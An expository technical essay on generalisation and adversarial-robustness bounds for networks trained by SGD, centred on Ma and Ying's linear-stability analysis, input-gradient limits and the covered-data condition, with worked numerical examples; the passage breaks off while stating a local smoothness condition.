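# Generalisation and adversarial robustness bounds for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, and the data assumptions behind them

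## What the bounds claim and why they need assumptions about the data

A generalisation bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on a trained model's error on data outside its training set. A robustness bound limits the harm that a small change to the input can do, including the most harmful change an adversary could choose. Both belong to statistical learning theory, and both are hard to prove for neural networks, because a network often has far more parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples, and many different parameter settings fit those examples equally well. Most of the theorems therefore cover only the settings that a particular training method reaches, usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a simplified variant.

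### SGD, gradient descent and gradient flow

In supervised learning a model learns from inputs that come with the right answers. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use a typical set-up. An input x is a list of d numbers, for instance the pixel values of an image, and it comes from an unknown probability distribution μ. A target function g gives the correct answer g(x). The training set consists of n independent draws x₁, …, xₙ with their labels yᵢ = g(xᵢ), and training adjusts the parameters W of a model f(x, W) until its outputs match the labels. A loss measures the mismatch on one example. Here it is the squared difference, ℓ(W; x, y) = (f(x, W) − y)², which leads to these definitions:

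- Training error: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(W; xᵢ, yᵢ), the average loss on the training examples.
- Population error: E ℓ(W; x, g(x)), the expected loss on a fresh input x from μ.
- Generalisation gap: population error minus training error.

An interpolating solution is a W with f(xᵢ, W) = yᵢ for every i. Its training error is zero, so its gap equals its population error. The two senses of "generalisation error" in the literature therefore agree for such a solution. Ma and Ying use the term for the population error, while Zhou, Liang and Zhang (2018), in *Understanding Generalization Error of SGD in Nonconvex Optimization*, use it for the size of the gap. For a model with a training error of 20% and a population error of 25%, the generalisation error is 25% in the first sense and 5% in the second.

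SGD lowers the training error step by step. At step t it picks a random batch of B training examples, computes for each the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and moves W against the average:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − (η/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(Wₜ), with the sum over the batch.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. Ma and Ying put a factor ½ in front of the training loss, which only rescales η. Full-batch gradient descent uses all n examples at every step, so its steps are deterministic. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which W moves continuously with velocity equal to minus the gradient of the training error.

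A one-parameter model shows the difference. Let f(x, w) = wx, take the training examples (1, 1) and (3, 3), and start at w = 0 with η = 0.05. The gradients of the two losses are −2 and −18. Full-batch gradient descent averages them to −10 and moves to w = 0.5. SGD with B = 1 moves to w = 0.1 or w = 0.9, depending on which example it samples. Gradient flow follows the curve w(t) = 1 − e^(−10t). All three methods approach w = 1, the only interpolating solution for this model. A large network has many interpolating solutions, and the methods may well end at different ones.

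A theorem about gradient flow does not automatically carry over to SGD. Ma and Ying point out that SGD's path approaches that of gradient descent as the learning rate goes to zero, so they conclude that any bias towards certain solutions that is specific to SGD must come from random batches combined with a learning rate that is not tiny. Their own analysis rests on linear stability. A minimum is linearly stable if SGD, linearised around it, does not drift away. The term "SGD" also covers different procedures. Ma and Ying keep the learning rate fixed, whereas Zhou and colleagues use one example per step and shrink the learning rate towards zero.

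### Robust error and adversarial training

Robust error replaces the loss at x by the worst loss in a neighbourhood of x. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it is

robust error = E [ max ℓ(W; x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all allowed changes δ.

Mądry and colleagues mostly allow every pixel to change by up to a fixed amount, while Ma and Ying limit the Euclidean length ‖δ‖ to a stated radius. The choice matters when comparing figures, because a tiny change to each of several thousand pixels can have a large Euclidean length.

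Adversarial training tries to make the same quantity small on the training set. For each example, an inner search takes a few gradient steps that increase the loss to find a damaging δ, and SGD then updates W on the altered input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that this search finds only some bad δ, so training minimises an underestimate of the true worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues used this method to reach an accuracy above 89% against their strongest attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A better attack can lower these measured accuracies, so a guarantee of robustness needs a different kind of argument.

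### Why a perfect fit guarantees nothing

If the training inputs are 0, 1, 2, …, 10 and each label equals its input, the line f(x) = x fits all eleven examples. So does the wavy function f(x) = x + 4 sin(πx), because sin(πx) is zero at every whole number. If the line is the true function and new inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, the line has a population error of 0 and the wavy function has an error of 8. If the wavy function is the true one, the errors swap. The training set is the same in both cases, so no calculation on it can determine which function generalises.

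Extra knowledge can come from the training method. A method that never produces a slope above 2 rules out the wavy function, whose slope reaches about 13.6, but this only helps if the true function also has small slopes. Extra knowledge can also come from the data. If μ places every new input within 0.01 of a whole number, the two functions never differ by more than about 0.13 at those inputs, and the population error of choosing the wrong one stays below 0.016.

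Real networks have this freedom. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports an experiment in which SGD, with its settings unchanged, fitted randomly assigned labels perfectly. On CIFAR-10, the error on new images approached 90%, the rate for guessing among ten classes, as the labels became fully random. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a problem for the older theory. If the networks could in effect express only simple functions, random labels should have produced a high training error. But training error was low with both true and random labels, and only the test error differed. A bound that ignores the relation between inputs and labels cannot reflect that difference, and Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier bounds for SGD for this reason.

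Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove a general version. Take d inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way (the largest such d is the VC dimension of the class), and let the training set contain at most half of them. Then any formula that estimates the population error from the training set and the fitted function alone is off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of the combinations of training method and distribution that they consider. The 1/8 arises because the fitted function may be the true one, with error 0, or an arbitrary function that fits the training set, which mislabels about half of the unseen half of the inputs, for an error of 1/4. The formula uses the same training set and fitted function in both cases, so its best estimate is 1/8, which is off by 1/8 either way.

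Gastpar and colleagues also show that if a training method learns certain parts of a rich class well, even a bound designed for that method cannot be close to the true error under every distribution. In one of their examples, with eleven possible labels, any estimate of the error is off by about 0.45 with a probability above 0.4. Guessing at random between the two possible error values would do almost as well. They advise either naming the distributions for which a bound is meant to be close or assuming something about the method that rules out this kind of learning.

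They add that other readings are possible, and that one may not care whether a bound is tight in every case, which seems fair. Their theorems don't rule out correct bounds for arbitrary data, and such bounds exist. But in the overparameterised setting, where many functions fit the training examples, a bound without a suitable assumption must be loose in some cases, and its user cannot tell from the statement whether theirs is one of them.

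### From a limit on slope to a safe radius

One way to derive both kinds of bound is to use the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output f(x) with respect to x. Its length is the model's steepest slope at that point. Suppose the sign of f(x) decides between two classes and f(x) = 1, so the margin, the output's distance from zero, is 1. If the slope is at most L all the way from x to x + δ, the output changes by at most L‖δ‖. The output has to fall by at least 1 to change sign, so an adversary needs ‖δ‖ to be at least 1/L.

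The safe radius is 0.1 for L = 10 and 0.001 for L = 1,000. Even a radius of 0.1 is small for an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If they range from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.1 spread evenly over them moves each value by about 0.0018, which is less than half of one brightness step in an 8-bit file.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, prove the version for several classes. They take a ball of radius R around x. For each rival class, they divide the winning score's lead at x by the steepest slope that the difference between the two scores reaches anywhere in the ball. The smallest of these ratios is a safe radius, as long as it does not exceed R. The slope must be bounded over the whole ball because a function can be flat at x and steep right beside it. A theorem that controls the input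 gradient only at the training points therefore does not by itself give a safe radius around them.

For linear classifiers, the formula gives the exact distance at which the decision changes. For networks, the result depends heavily on where the slope is measured. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the slope limits computed for a ball were up to eight times smaller than global estimates. With a single global limit L on the whole vector of scores, the Euclidean radius is margin/(√2·L). No larger radius holds for every function with that limit, because *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) describes a function that attains this one.

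A large margin alone does not make a network robust. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. It starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 has a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 at its image, which by the formula requires a margin of only about 0.34. They also stress that such a certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that confidently mistakes a cat for a dog may do so throughout the certified ball, so low robust error requires predictions to be correct as well as stable.

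### How to read a bound

An upper bound limits how large the error can be, and a lower bound limits how small. In this literature, a lower bound is usually an example of data, or of a training method, for which the error is at least a certain size. The rate describes how a bound shrinks as n grows. At a rate of 1/√n, four times the data halves the bound. Notation such as O(1/√n), or the sign ≲, leaves out a constant factor, which can matter a great deal: 100/√n has the same rate as 1/√n, but as a bound on an error rate it is useless until n passes 10,000. Requiring more confidence also makes a bound larger. The main bound of Zhou and colleagues grows about threefold if it must hold with probability 99% instead of 90%.

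A bound is vacuous if it is no better than what holds for every model, such as an error rate of at most 100%. Gastpar and colleagues also call a bound vacuous if it does not beat random guessing, which has an error rate of 90% for ten equally common classes. For the squared loss, the trivial bound depends on the scale of the outputs. If the model and target both stay between −M and M, the population error cannot exceed 4M².

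An upper bound can be tight in two senses. It is tight in the worst case if a lower bound matches it, perhaps up to constants, and tight for a given model if its value is close to that model's actual error.

Work on algorithmic stability, the property that replacing one training example changes the result little, illustrates the worst-case sense. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and such a replacement changes the loss at any point by at most γ, the classical bound on the gap is of order (γ + 1/n)√n, as Feldman and Vondrak (2018) recount in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. For n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01 this is 1.01, which is vacuous. Feldman and Vondrak improved the order to √(γ + 1/n), or 0.10 in this case, and later work reached γ + 1/√n, or 0.02. All three figures leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on the confidence level. Liu and Lu (2020)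 then proved a lower bound of the same order in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, so stability alone cannot yield a better rate. An individual stable method may still have a gap far below 0.02.

Any theorem of this kind can be judged by which solutions it covers, what it assumes about the data, which quantity it bounds, and how tight the bound is, in either sense. It may cover all interpolating solutions, only those at which SGD is linearly stable, or whatever a method returns after a set number of steps. The bounded quantity may be the population error, the generalisation gap or the robust error.

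Ma and Ying's main theorem covers interpolating solutions that are linearly stable for SGD, where the model also meets a smoothness condition. It assumes that all but a fraction ε of new inputs lie within a distance δ of some training input. It bounds the population error by roughly n^(1/k)·δ² + ε·M², where n is the number of training points, k is the order of stability, and M caps the outputs of both model and target. The fourth question is harder to answer because the omitted constants include the size of the network's first-layer weights and the learning rate, and because δ depends on how densely n training points can fill the region where the data lie.

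## How the stability of SGD limits a network's sensitivity to its input

Ma and Ying's bounds on error and robustness both use a limit on the input gradient at and near the training points. They derive this limit from stability, which restricts how strongly the output at a training point can depend on the parameters. Because of the structure of the first layer, this also restricts how strongly the output can depend on the input.

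### A minimum that gradient descent keeps and SGD leaves

The stability argument began with Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*. If training switches from gradient descent to SGD close to a minimum, with the same learning rate, SGD sometimes leaves quickly and settles at a different minimum. A model with one parameter w and two training examples reproduces this. The losses on the two examples are

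ℓ₁(w) = min{w², 0.1(w − 1)²} and ℓ₂(w) = min{w², 1.9(w − 1)²}.

Both are zero at w = 0 and at w = 1. Near w = 0 both have a second derivative of 2. Near w = 1 the second derivatives are 0.2 and 3.8, which also average 2. (The paper's text gives half these values, but its reported spread of 1.8 matches 0.2 and 3.8.) Gradient descent depends only on the average, so it behaves the same way near both minima. With η = 0.7, each step multiplies the displacement from the nearby minimum by 1 − 0.7·2 = −0.4, so it converges.

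Near w = 1, by contrast, SGD with one example per step multiplies w − 1 by 0.86 when it draws the first example and by −1.66 when it draws the second. The mean squared distance from w = 1 therefore grows by a factor of (0.86² + 1.66²)/2 ≈ 1.75 per step. Near w = 0, SGD multiplies w by −0.4 whichever example it draws, so the distance from w = 0 shrinks. SGD therefore leaves w = 1 and ends at w = 0, as Wu and colleagues saw in simulation.

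For any one-parameter model whose examples have curvatures with mean h and standard deviation s, each SGD step multiplies the mean squared distance from the minimum by (1 − ηh)² + η²s². Stability requires only the first term to be at most 1 for gradient descent, but the whole sum to be at most 1 for SGD, which also limits how much the curvature can vary between examples.

With many parameters, let Hᵢ be the Hessian of the loss on example i, H their average, and Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ Hᵢ² − H². Wu and colleagues call the square root of Σ's largest eigenvalue the non-uniformity. They show that a minimum is stable for SGD if

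λ_max{ (I − ηH)² + η²·(n − B)/(B(n − 1))·Σ } ≤ 1,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. This condition can hold only if the sharpness is at most 2/η and, for B much smaller than n, the non-uniformity is at most about √B/η. With more than one parameter the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a minimum that exceeds the second limit may still be stable.

Both limits held in tests on small networks with 1,000 training images. On FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), gradient descent with η = 0.1 reached a sharpness of 19.6, just under the limit of 20. With η = 0.01 it reached only 53.5, far below the limit of 200. On CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, gradient descent found minima with a non-uniformity of about 350, while SGD with batches of 4 found minima with a non-uniformity of about 100, half its limit.

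Wu and colleagues also started SGD from a solution found by gradient descent, with a non-uniformity of 51.7. With η = 0.1, the limits on non-uniformity are 10, 20 and 100 for batch sizes of 1, 4 and 100. SGD left the minimum with batch sizes of 1 and 4 and stayed with a batch size of 100. In all these networks, sharpness and non-uniformity rose and fell together. The theory doesn't predict this correlation, but the correlation may partly explain why small batches find flatter minima.

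### Linear stability of order k

Ma and Ying extend the analysis from the mean squared distance to higher powers. Write aᵢ for the gradient of the output f(xᵢ, W) with respect to the parameters, taken at an interpolating solution W*. With a loss of ½(f − y)², the Hessian on example i is

aᵢaᵢᵀ + (f(xᵢ, W*) − yᵢ)·∇²f(xᵢ, W*).

The model fits the example exactly, so the second term is zero. The loss on example i then has curvature ‖aᵢ‖² in the direction of aᵢ and none in any perpendicular direction. If vₜ is the displacement of the parameters from W* after t steps, the linearised form of SGD is

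vₜ₊₁ = (I − (η/B) Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ) vₜ, with the sum over the batch.

For B = 1, a step multiplies the part of vₜ along aᵢ by 1 − η‖aᵢ‖² and leaves the rest unchanged.

The k-th moment of vₜ, written E vₜ^⊗k, is the array of expected values of all products of k coordinates of vₜ. It is the mean for k = 1 and the matrix of second moments for k = 2. Ma and Ying call W* k-th order linearly stable if some constant C satisfies

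‖E vₜ^⊗k‖ ≤ C·‖E v₀^⊗k‖

for every t and every distribution of the starting displacement v₀. The norm here is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

SGD draws each batch independently of vₜ, so one step multiplies the k-th moment by a fixed matrix Tₖ, the average of (I − (η/B) Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)^⊗k over all possible batches. By their Theorem 1, W* is k-th order stable if and only if Tₖ never lengthens an array that can occur as a k-th moment. If Tₖ never lengthens such an array, the definition of stability holds with C = 1. If Tₖ does lengthen one, that array has a component along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value, because Tₖ is symmetric. Repeated steps make this component grow without limit, so W* is not k-th order stable.

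### What stability demands of the parameter gradients

Theorem 2 turns this into a limit on the gradients. If W* is k-th order stable, every parameter j satisfies

(1/n) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ^(2k) ≤ 2^k·B^(k−1)/η^k,

where aᵢⱼ is the derivative of the output at xᵢ with respect to parameter j. The proof applies Theorem 1 to a displacement of length 1 along parameter j alone.

1. The k-th moment of this displacement has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1. After one step, the same entry is the average over batches of (1 − t)^k, where t = (η/B) Σ aᵢⱼ² over the batch. By Theorem 1 its size is at most 1, so the average of (t − 1)^k is at most 1 as well.
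2. Every t ≥ 0 satisfies t^k ≤ 2^(k−1)·((t − 1)^k + 1). The average of t^k is therefore at most 2^(k−1)·2 = 2^k.
3. A sum of k-th powers of non-negative numbers is at most the k-th power of their sum. Hence (η/B)^k Σ aᵢⱼ^(2k) ≤ t^k for each batch.
4. Each example belongs to a fraction B/n of the batches. Averaging the last inequality over batches gives (η^k/B^(k−1))·(1/n) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ^(2k) ≤ 2^k, which rearranges to the theorem.

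We can check this on the model with two minima, whose squared gradients at w = 1 are 0.2 and 3.8. For even k, the exact condition is that the average of |1 − 0.2η|^k and |1 − 3.8η|^k is at most 1.

| Order k | Largest η at which w = 1 is stable | Largest η that Theorem 2 permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.548 | 0.626 |
| very large, even | 0.526 | 0.526 |

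The theorem is exact at both ends here and somewhat loose in between. Odd orders above 1 need care because positive and negative factors can cancel. For example, with η = 0.6, the third moment stays bounded although the second grows.

For k = 1, the stability condition doesn't depend on the batch size. The mean of vₜ follows the path of full-batch gradient descent, so first-order stability only requires the sharpness to be at most 2/η. Higher-order stability also limits outliers. Theorem 2 implies that no single aᵢⱼ² can exceed (2B/η)·(n/B)^(1/k). With 5,000 examples, batches of 20 and η = 0.1, this limit is 100,000 for k = 1, about 6,300 for k = 2 and about 2,500 for k = 3, and it approaches 400 as k grows. The factor n^(1/k) in the main error bound comes from this limit.

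Smaller batches tighten the limit for every k above 1. First-order stability alone gives the inequality of Theorem 2 with n in place of B, so the gain from random batches is a factor of (n/B)^(k−1), which is 250 for k = 2 in the example just given.

### Does SGD have to be stable at high order?

SGD can converge to a minimum that is not linearly stable in the higher moments, although Ma and Ying write that without linear stability the actual iterates can never converge to it. With η = 0.54 in the two-minimum model, the factors at w = 1 are 0.892 and −1.052, so a typical path shrinks by about 6% every two steps and converges. The twelfth moment still grows because of rare runs in which SGD keeps drawing the second example.

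The Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithm of the growth per step, describes the typical path. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that SGD is stable in probability at a point exactly when this exponent is negative, and *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) treats a negative exponent as the correct counterpart of gradient descent's stability condition. In the model above, the exponent is negative for η below 0.559, while the second moment starts to grow at 0.552, which is only slightly lower. According to *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026), the two criteria nearly coincide for most processes, although the second moment is more sensitive to heavy tails. Second-order stability is therefore a fairly natural assumption about the minima that SGD finds, but stability at high k is an additional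 assumption that convergence alone doesn't justify.

Second-order stability may also limit the sharpness only slightly more than gradient descent does. In *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023) point out that Theorem 1 leaves a hard optimisation problem even for k = 2, and they reduce it to an eigenvalue formula for the largest stable learning rate. This rate never falls as the batch size B grows. It equals the largest stable learning rate of a process that takes a step on a single example with probability about 1/B and a full-batch step otherwise.

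In their tests of one-hidden-layer networks on a subset of MNIST, the minima found with batches of 32 or more had a sharpness of practically 2/η, as with gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) also describes the gap between the two thresholds as often very small at practical batch sizes. Its size depends on how much the Hessians differ between examples.

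### From parameters to inputs through the first layer

Most networks begin by multiplying the input by a matrix of weights W₁, so the output depends on x only through the product W₁x. Let g be the derivative of the output with respect to this product. The chain rule gives

∇_W₁ f = g·xᵀ and ∇ₓ f = W₁ᵀg.

The first has length ‖g‖·‖x‖. The second has length at most ‖W₁‖·‖g‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which W₁ can stretch a vector. Eliminating ‖g‖ gives

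‖∇ₓ f‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖)·‖∇_W₁ f‖.

The first layer multiplies its weights W₁ by the input x, so both affect the output through their product. If the output is not very sensitive to W₁, it is therefore also not very sensitive to x, provided that W₁ is not too large and x is not too small.

At an interpolating solution the Hessian of the training loss is the average of the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ, so its trace is (1/n) Σᵢ ‖aᵢ‖². (Ma and Ying call this trace the "flatness", although a flat minimum has a small one.) Since the first-layer weights are among the parameters, it follows that

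(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓ f(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖²/minᵢ‖xᵢ‖²)·trace.

This inequality holds at any interpolating solution, whichever method found it. SGD enters through the size of the trace. Theorem 3 combines the first-layer argument with Theorem 2 and gives, for a k-th order stable solution with w parameters,

( (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓ f(xᵢ)‖₂ₖ^(2k) )^(1/(2k)) ≤ (‖W₁ᵀ‖₂ₖ/minᵢ‖xᵢ‖₂ₖ)·(w/B)^(1/(2k))·√(2B/η).

The subscript 2k denotes the norm that sums the 2k-th powers of the coordinates. For k = 1, this is the Euclidean length. The left-hand side is a discrete Sobolev seminorm, which measures how steep a function is on average. A larger k gives more weight to the steepest points.

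The number of parameters appears because Theorem 2 bounds each parameter separately and the proof then adds up all w bounds. For the 898,510-parameter network that Wu and colleagues used, with B = 20 and η = 0.1, the product of the last two factors is about 4,240 for k = 1, 290 for k = 2 and 120 for k = 3. Part of this fall comes only from the change of norm, because for an input with 784 coordinates, the Euclidean length can be up to 5.3 times the norm for k = 2 and 9.2 times the norm for k = 3.

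Later work removed the dependence on w. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) bounds the trace by 2/η, regardless of the number of parameters or examples. A bound of this kind also follows from a necessary condition for second-order stability that Mulayoff and Michaeli prove,

η ≤ 2·trace(H) / ( (1 − p)·‖H‖² + (p/n) Σᵢ ‖aᵢ‖⁴ ), with p = (n − B)/(B(n − 1)),

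where ‖H‖² is the sum of H's squared entries. The average of ‖aᵢ‖⁴ is at least the square of the average of ‖aᵢ‖², which is the squared trace. Dropping the term with ‖H‖² then leaves trace(H) ≤ 2/(pη). This is 2/η for single-example batches and roughly 2B/η for larger batches that are still small compared with n.

In the example, that lowers the limit on the trace from about 18 million to about 400. If ‖W₁‖ is 2.27 and every input has length 10, the root-mean-square slope at the training points is then at most about 4.5, compared with a limit of 960 from Theorem 3 with k = 1.

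The same structure extends the bound to inputs near a training point x*. For a nearby input x, some altered first layer W₁′ satisfies W₁′x* = W₁x, so the network's output at x equals the output of the altered network at x*. The smallest such change to the weights has length at most ‖W₁‖·‖x − x*‖/‖x*‖. Ma and Ying now assume local smoothness, meaning that within a given distance of W* the parameter gradient at a training point stays below C times its value at W* plus one. The input gradient at x is then at most

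(C·‖W₁ᵀ‖₂ₖ/‖x*‖₂ₖ)·(‖∇_W f(x*)‖₂ₖ + 1).

Theorem 4 integrates this over all balls of radius δ around the training points. If no point lies in more than K of these balls and their union has volume V, the Sobolev seminorm on the union is at most

(KV)^(1/(2k))·(2C·‖W₁ᵀ‖₂ₖ/minᵢ‖xᵢ‖₂ₖ)·( (w/B)^(1/(2k))·√(2B/η) + 1 ).

For every training point xᵢ, the radius δ can be at most the smoothness distance times ‖xᵢ‖/‖W₁‖. A network with a large ‖W₁‖ therefore has a looser bound that also covers smaller balls. The constant C is a separate assumption about the network and doesn't follow from stability.

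### A check on two neurons

For example, suppose a network has two inputs and two ReLU neurons, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The neurons have input weights (1, 0) and (0, 2) and output weights 2 and 1. The only training example is x = (3, 4) with label 14. The neurons output 3 and 8, so f(x) = 2·3 + 1·8 = 14, which matches the label, and the network interpolates.

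Here g = (2, 1) and ‖x‖ = 5. The gradient with respect to the first-layer weights has entries 6, 8, 3 and 4, so its length is √125 ≈ 11.2. The input gradient is 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 2) = (2, 2), which has length 2.83. Since ‖W₁‖ = 2, the first inequality implies that this length is at most (2/5)·11.2 ≈ 4.47.

The derivatives with respect to the two output weights are 3 and 8, which add 73 to the trace and bring it to 198. The limit based on the trace is (2/5)·√198 ≈ 5.63. With a single example the trace equals the sharpness, so the minimum is stable for η up to 2/198 ≈ 0.0101. If we knew only that it is stable at η = 0.01, we would bound the slope by (2/5)·√200 ≈ 5.66, which is twice the true value.

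### The 2021 experiments

Ma and Ying tested whether the two kinds of gradient really move together in trained networks. They used three small image sets:

- FashionMNIST: five classes with 1,000 images each, and a fully connected ReLU network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons.
- CIFAR-10: two classes with 1,000 images each, and a small convolutional network in the style of the VGG family.
- CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes: ten classes with 500 images each, and a 14-layer residual network.

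One series of runs varied the learning rate with the batch size fixed at 20. The other varied the batch size with the learning rate fixed at 0.1, or 0.05 for the residual network. Each setting had five runs of 100,000 steps, or 50,000 for the residual network. The root-mean-square lengths of the parameter gradient and the input gradient over the training set were computed at the end of training.

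The two quantities rose and fell together in the scatter plots for all three data sets, and both were small after training with large learning rates and small batches. The match was still strong in most cases for k = 2 and k = 3, which they tried only on the first two data sets. They gave no correlation coefficients or error bars, and they did all the runs on a laptop without a graphics processor. The results are early evidence from small networks, and the experiments were well below the scale of even the full data sets of the time.

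The correlation is also stronger than the inequality can explain. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) note in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* that the factor ‖W₁‖/minᵢ‖xᵢ‖ varies so much between settings that the bound can rise while the trace falls. Even after they replaced the smallest input norm with an average over all inputs, the measured sensitivity sometimes correlated negatively with the bound, although it correlated positively with the trace.

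Their remedy applies the first-layer argument to every layer. Each layer multiplies its own input by weights, so the trace also limits how strongly the output reacts to changes inside the network. The sum of these sensitivities correlated positively with its bound in all their tests. They also extended the argument to networks with several outputs, whereas Ma and Ying's theorems assume a single output. When they trained an 11-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 20 and learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the higher rates led to a smaller trace and also to a lower sensitivity, which the upper bound alone does not imply.

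### Rescaling the layers

A ReLU neuron's output doubles if its input weights double, so doubling all first-layer weights and halving the second-layer weights leaves the network's function unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) uses this to show that several measures of flatness can change greatly while the network computes the same outputs, and so generalises equally well. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) concludes that rescaling can arbitrarily change the correlation between flatness and generalisation.

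In the two-neuron network, multiplying the first layer by α and dividing the second by α changes the trace to 125/α² + 73α².

| α | ‖W₁‖ | Trace | Largest stable η | True slope | Limit from the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 12,501 | 0.00016 | 2.83 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 2 | 198 | 0.0101 | 2.83 | 5.63 |
| 10 | 20 | 7,301 | 0.00027 | 2.83 | 342 |

The inequality holds in every row because ‖W₁‖ changes along with the trace, but the bound is not always useful. It is best at the sharpest of the three minima and nearly worthless when the first-layer weights are large. Theorem 3 therefore remains correct despite the objection, but it cannot be read as a limit set by flatness alone.

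Ma and Ying concede that rescaling can make ‖W₁‖ arbitrarily large, but argue that SGD does not find such unbalanced solutions in practice. Their argument uses the fact that scaling a neuron's input weights u by α and its output weights c by 1/α leaves the training loss L unchanged. Differentiating at α = 1 gives u·∂L/∂u = c·∂L/∂c. Under gradient flow, ‖u‖² and ‖c‖² therefore change at the same rate and their difference stays constant, so a network that starts with layers of similar size can't end with a huge first layer and a tiny second one.

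They also measured ‖W₁‖ in the FashionMNIST network. It rose from 1.03 at the start to 1.22 after 1,000 steps and 2.01 after 10,000, then levelled off, reaching 2.26 after 20,000 and 2.27 after 50,000. This growth alone doubles the bound for a given trace. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) offers some independent support from six-layer ReLU networks trained to remove noise from images of digits. The layers amplified their inputs by moderate factors at the flat minima that SGD found with a large step size. The factors tended to be high at the sharp minima that Adam, another training method, found with a small step size.

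Neither part of the reply bounds ‖W₁‖. The conservation law is exact only for gradient flow. One step of SGD changes ‖u‖² − ‖c‖² by η² times the difference between the squared gradient norms for u and c. These changes can add up over 100,000 steps, and the stability argument relies on learning rates that are not tiny. Even if the difference were conserved exactly, both layers could grow together. The measurements cover one architecture on one data set, and the published values stop halfway through the 100,000 training steps.

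Stability limits rescaling in the two-neuron example, where a trace of at most 200 keeps α between about 0.98 and 1.33, but it doesn't limit ‖W₁‖ in general. Changing the first neuron's input weights from (1, 0) to (81, −60) doesn't change that neuron's output at x = (3, 4), because the change is perpendicular to x. The network's output is still 14, the trace is still 198 and the minimum is still stable at η = 0.01, but the input gradient's length is now about 200.

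Every update to the input weights is a multiple of the training input, so SGD would reach this solution only if the initial weights already contained the large perpendicular component. A moderate ‖W₁‖ therefore depends on the initial weights as well as on stability. Theorem 3 makes no assumption about the initial weights, so its bound can be computed only after measuring ‖W₁‖ in the trained network.

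## Data covered by the training points: one bound on error and one on robustness

A bound on the model's slope near the training points limits the error on a new input only if that input is close to one of them. An interpolating solution is correct at the nearest training point, and neither the model nor the target can change much over a short distance. Ma and Ying use this argument to bound the population error (Theorem 6) and the effect of perturbations (Theorem 7). Both theorems use a bound on the input gradient (Theorem 5), which requires the network to be locally smooth. Theorem 6 also requires a condition on the data.

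### The covered condition

A distribution μ satisfies the (n, δ, ε₁, ε₂)-covered condition if, with probability at least 1 − ε₁ over the draw of n training inputs, a new input x from μ satisfies

P( minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖ > δ ) < ε₂.

Here ε₂ limits the share of new inputs that lie further than δ from every training input, and ε₁ is the chance of drawing a training set for which that limit fails. Every distribution meets the condition for some choice of the four numbers, so its usefulness depends on how small δ and ε₂ can be for a given n.

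The share of new inputs left uncovered depends mostly on dimension. Suppose μ is uniform on a line segment of length 1, with n = 100 and δ = 0.02. Then about 2% of new inputs are uncovered on average. The uncovered share is about 88% on a unit square and 99.7% in a unit cube. Covering 98% would take roughly 3,200 training points on the square and 120,000 in the cube.

For a general distribution, we can cut the region where the data lie into N pieces of diameter at most δ. A new input is uncovered only if its piece contains no training input. A piece with probability p stays empty with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds at most p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected uncovered share, which is never more than 1/(e·n), where e ≈ 2.718. The expected uncovered share is therefore at most N/(e·n), and with probability at least 1 − ε₁ the actual share is at most N/(e·n·ε₁). Both bounds hold however unevenly μ is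 spread over the pieces.

The number N is a covering number, and it is of order (1/δ)^m for data of intrinsic dimension m. *A study of the classification of low-dimensional data with supervised manifold learning* (2015) uses a covering number in a similar argument and notes this geometric growth with m. The number of coordinates d matters much less, which is why Ma and Ying recommend their bounds for data near a union of low-dimensional surfaces.

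### The local smoothness condition

Theorem 4 already uses this condition on the parameter gradient ∇_W f at the training inputs. For some positive numbers C and ρ, every parameter setting W′ within distance ρ of W* must satisfy

‖∇_W f(xᵢ, W′)‖₂ₖ ≤ C·( ‖∇_W f(xᵢ, W*)‖₂ₖ + 1 ).

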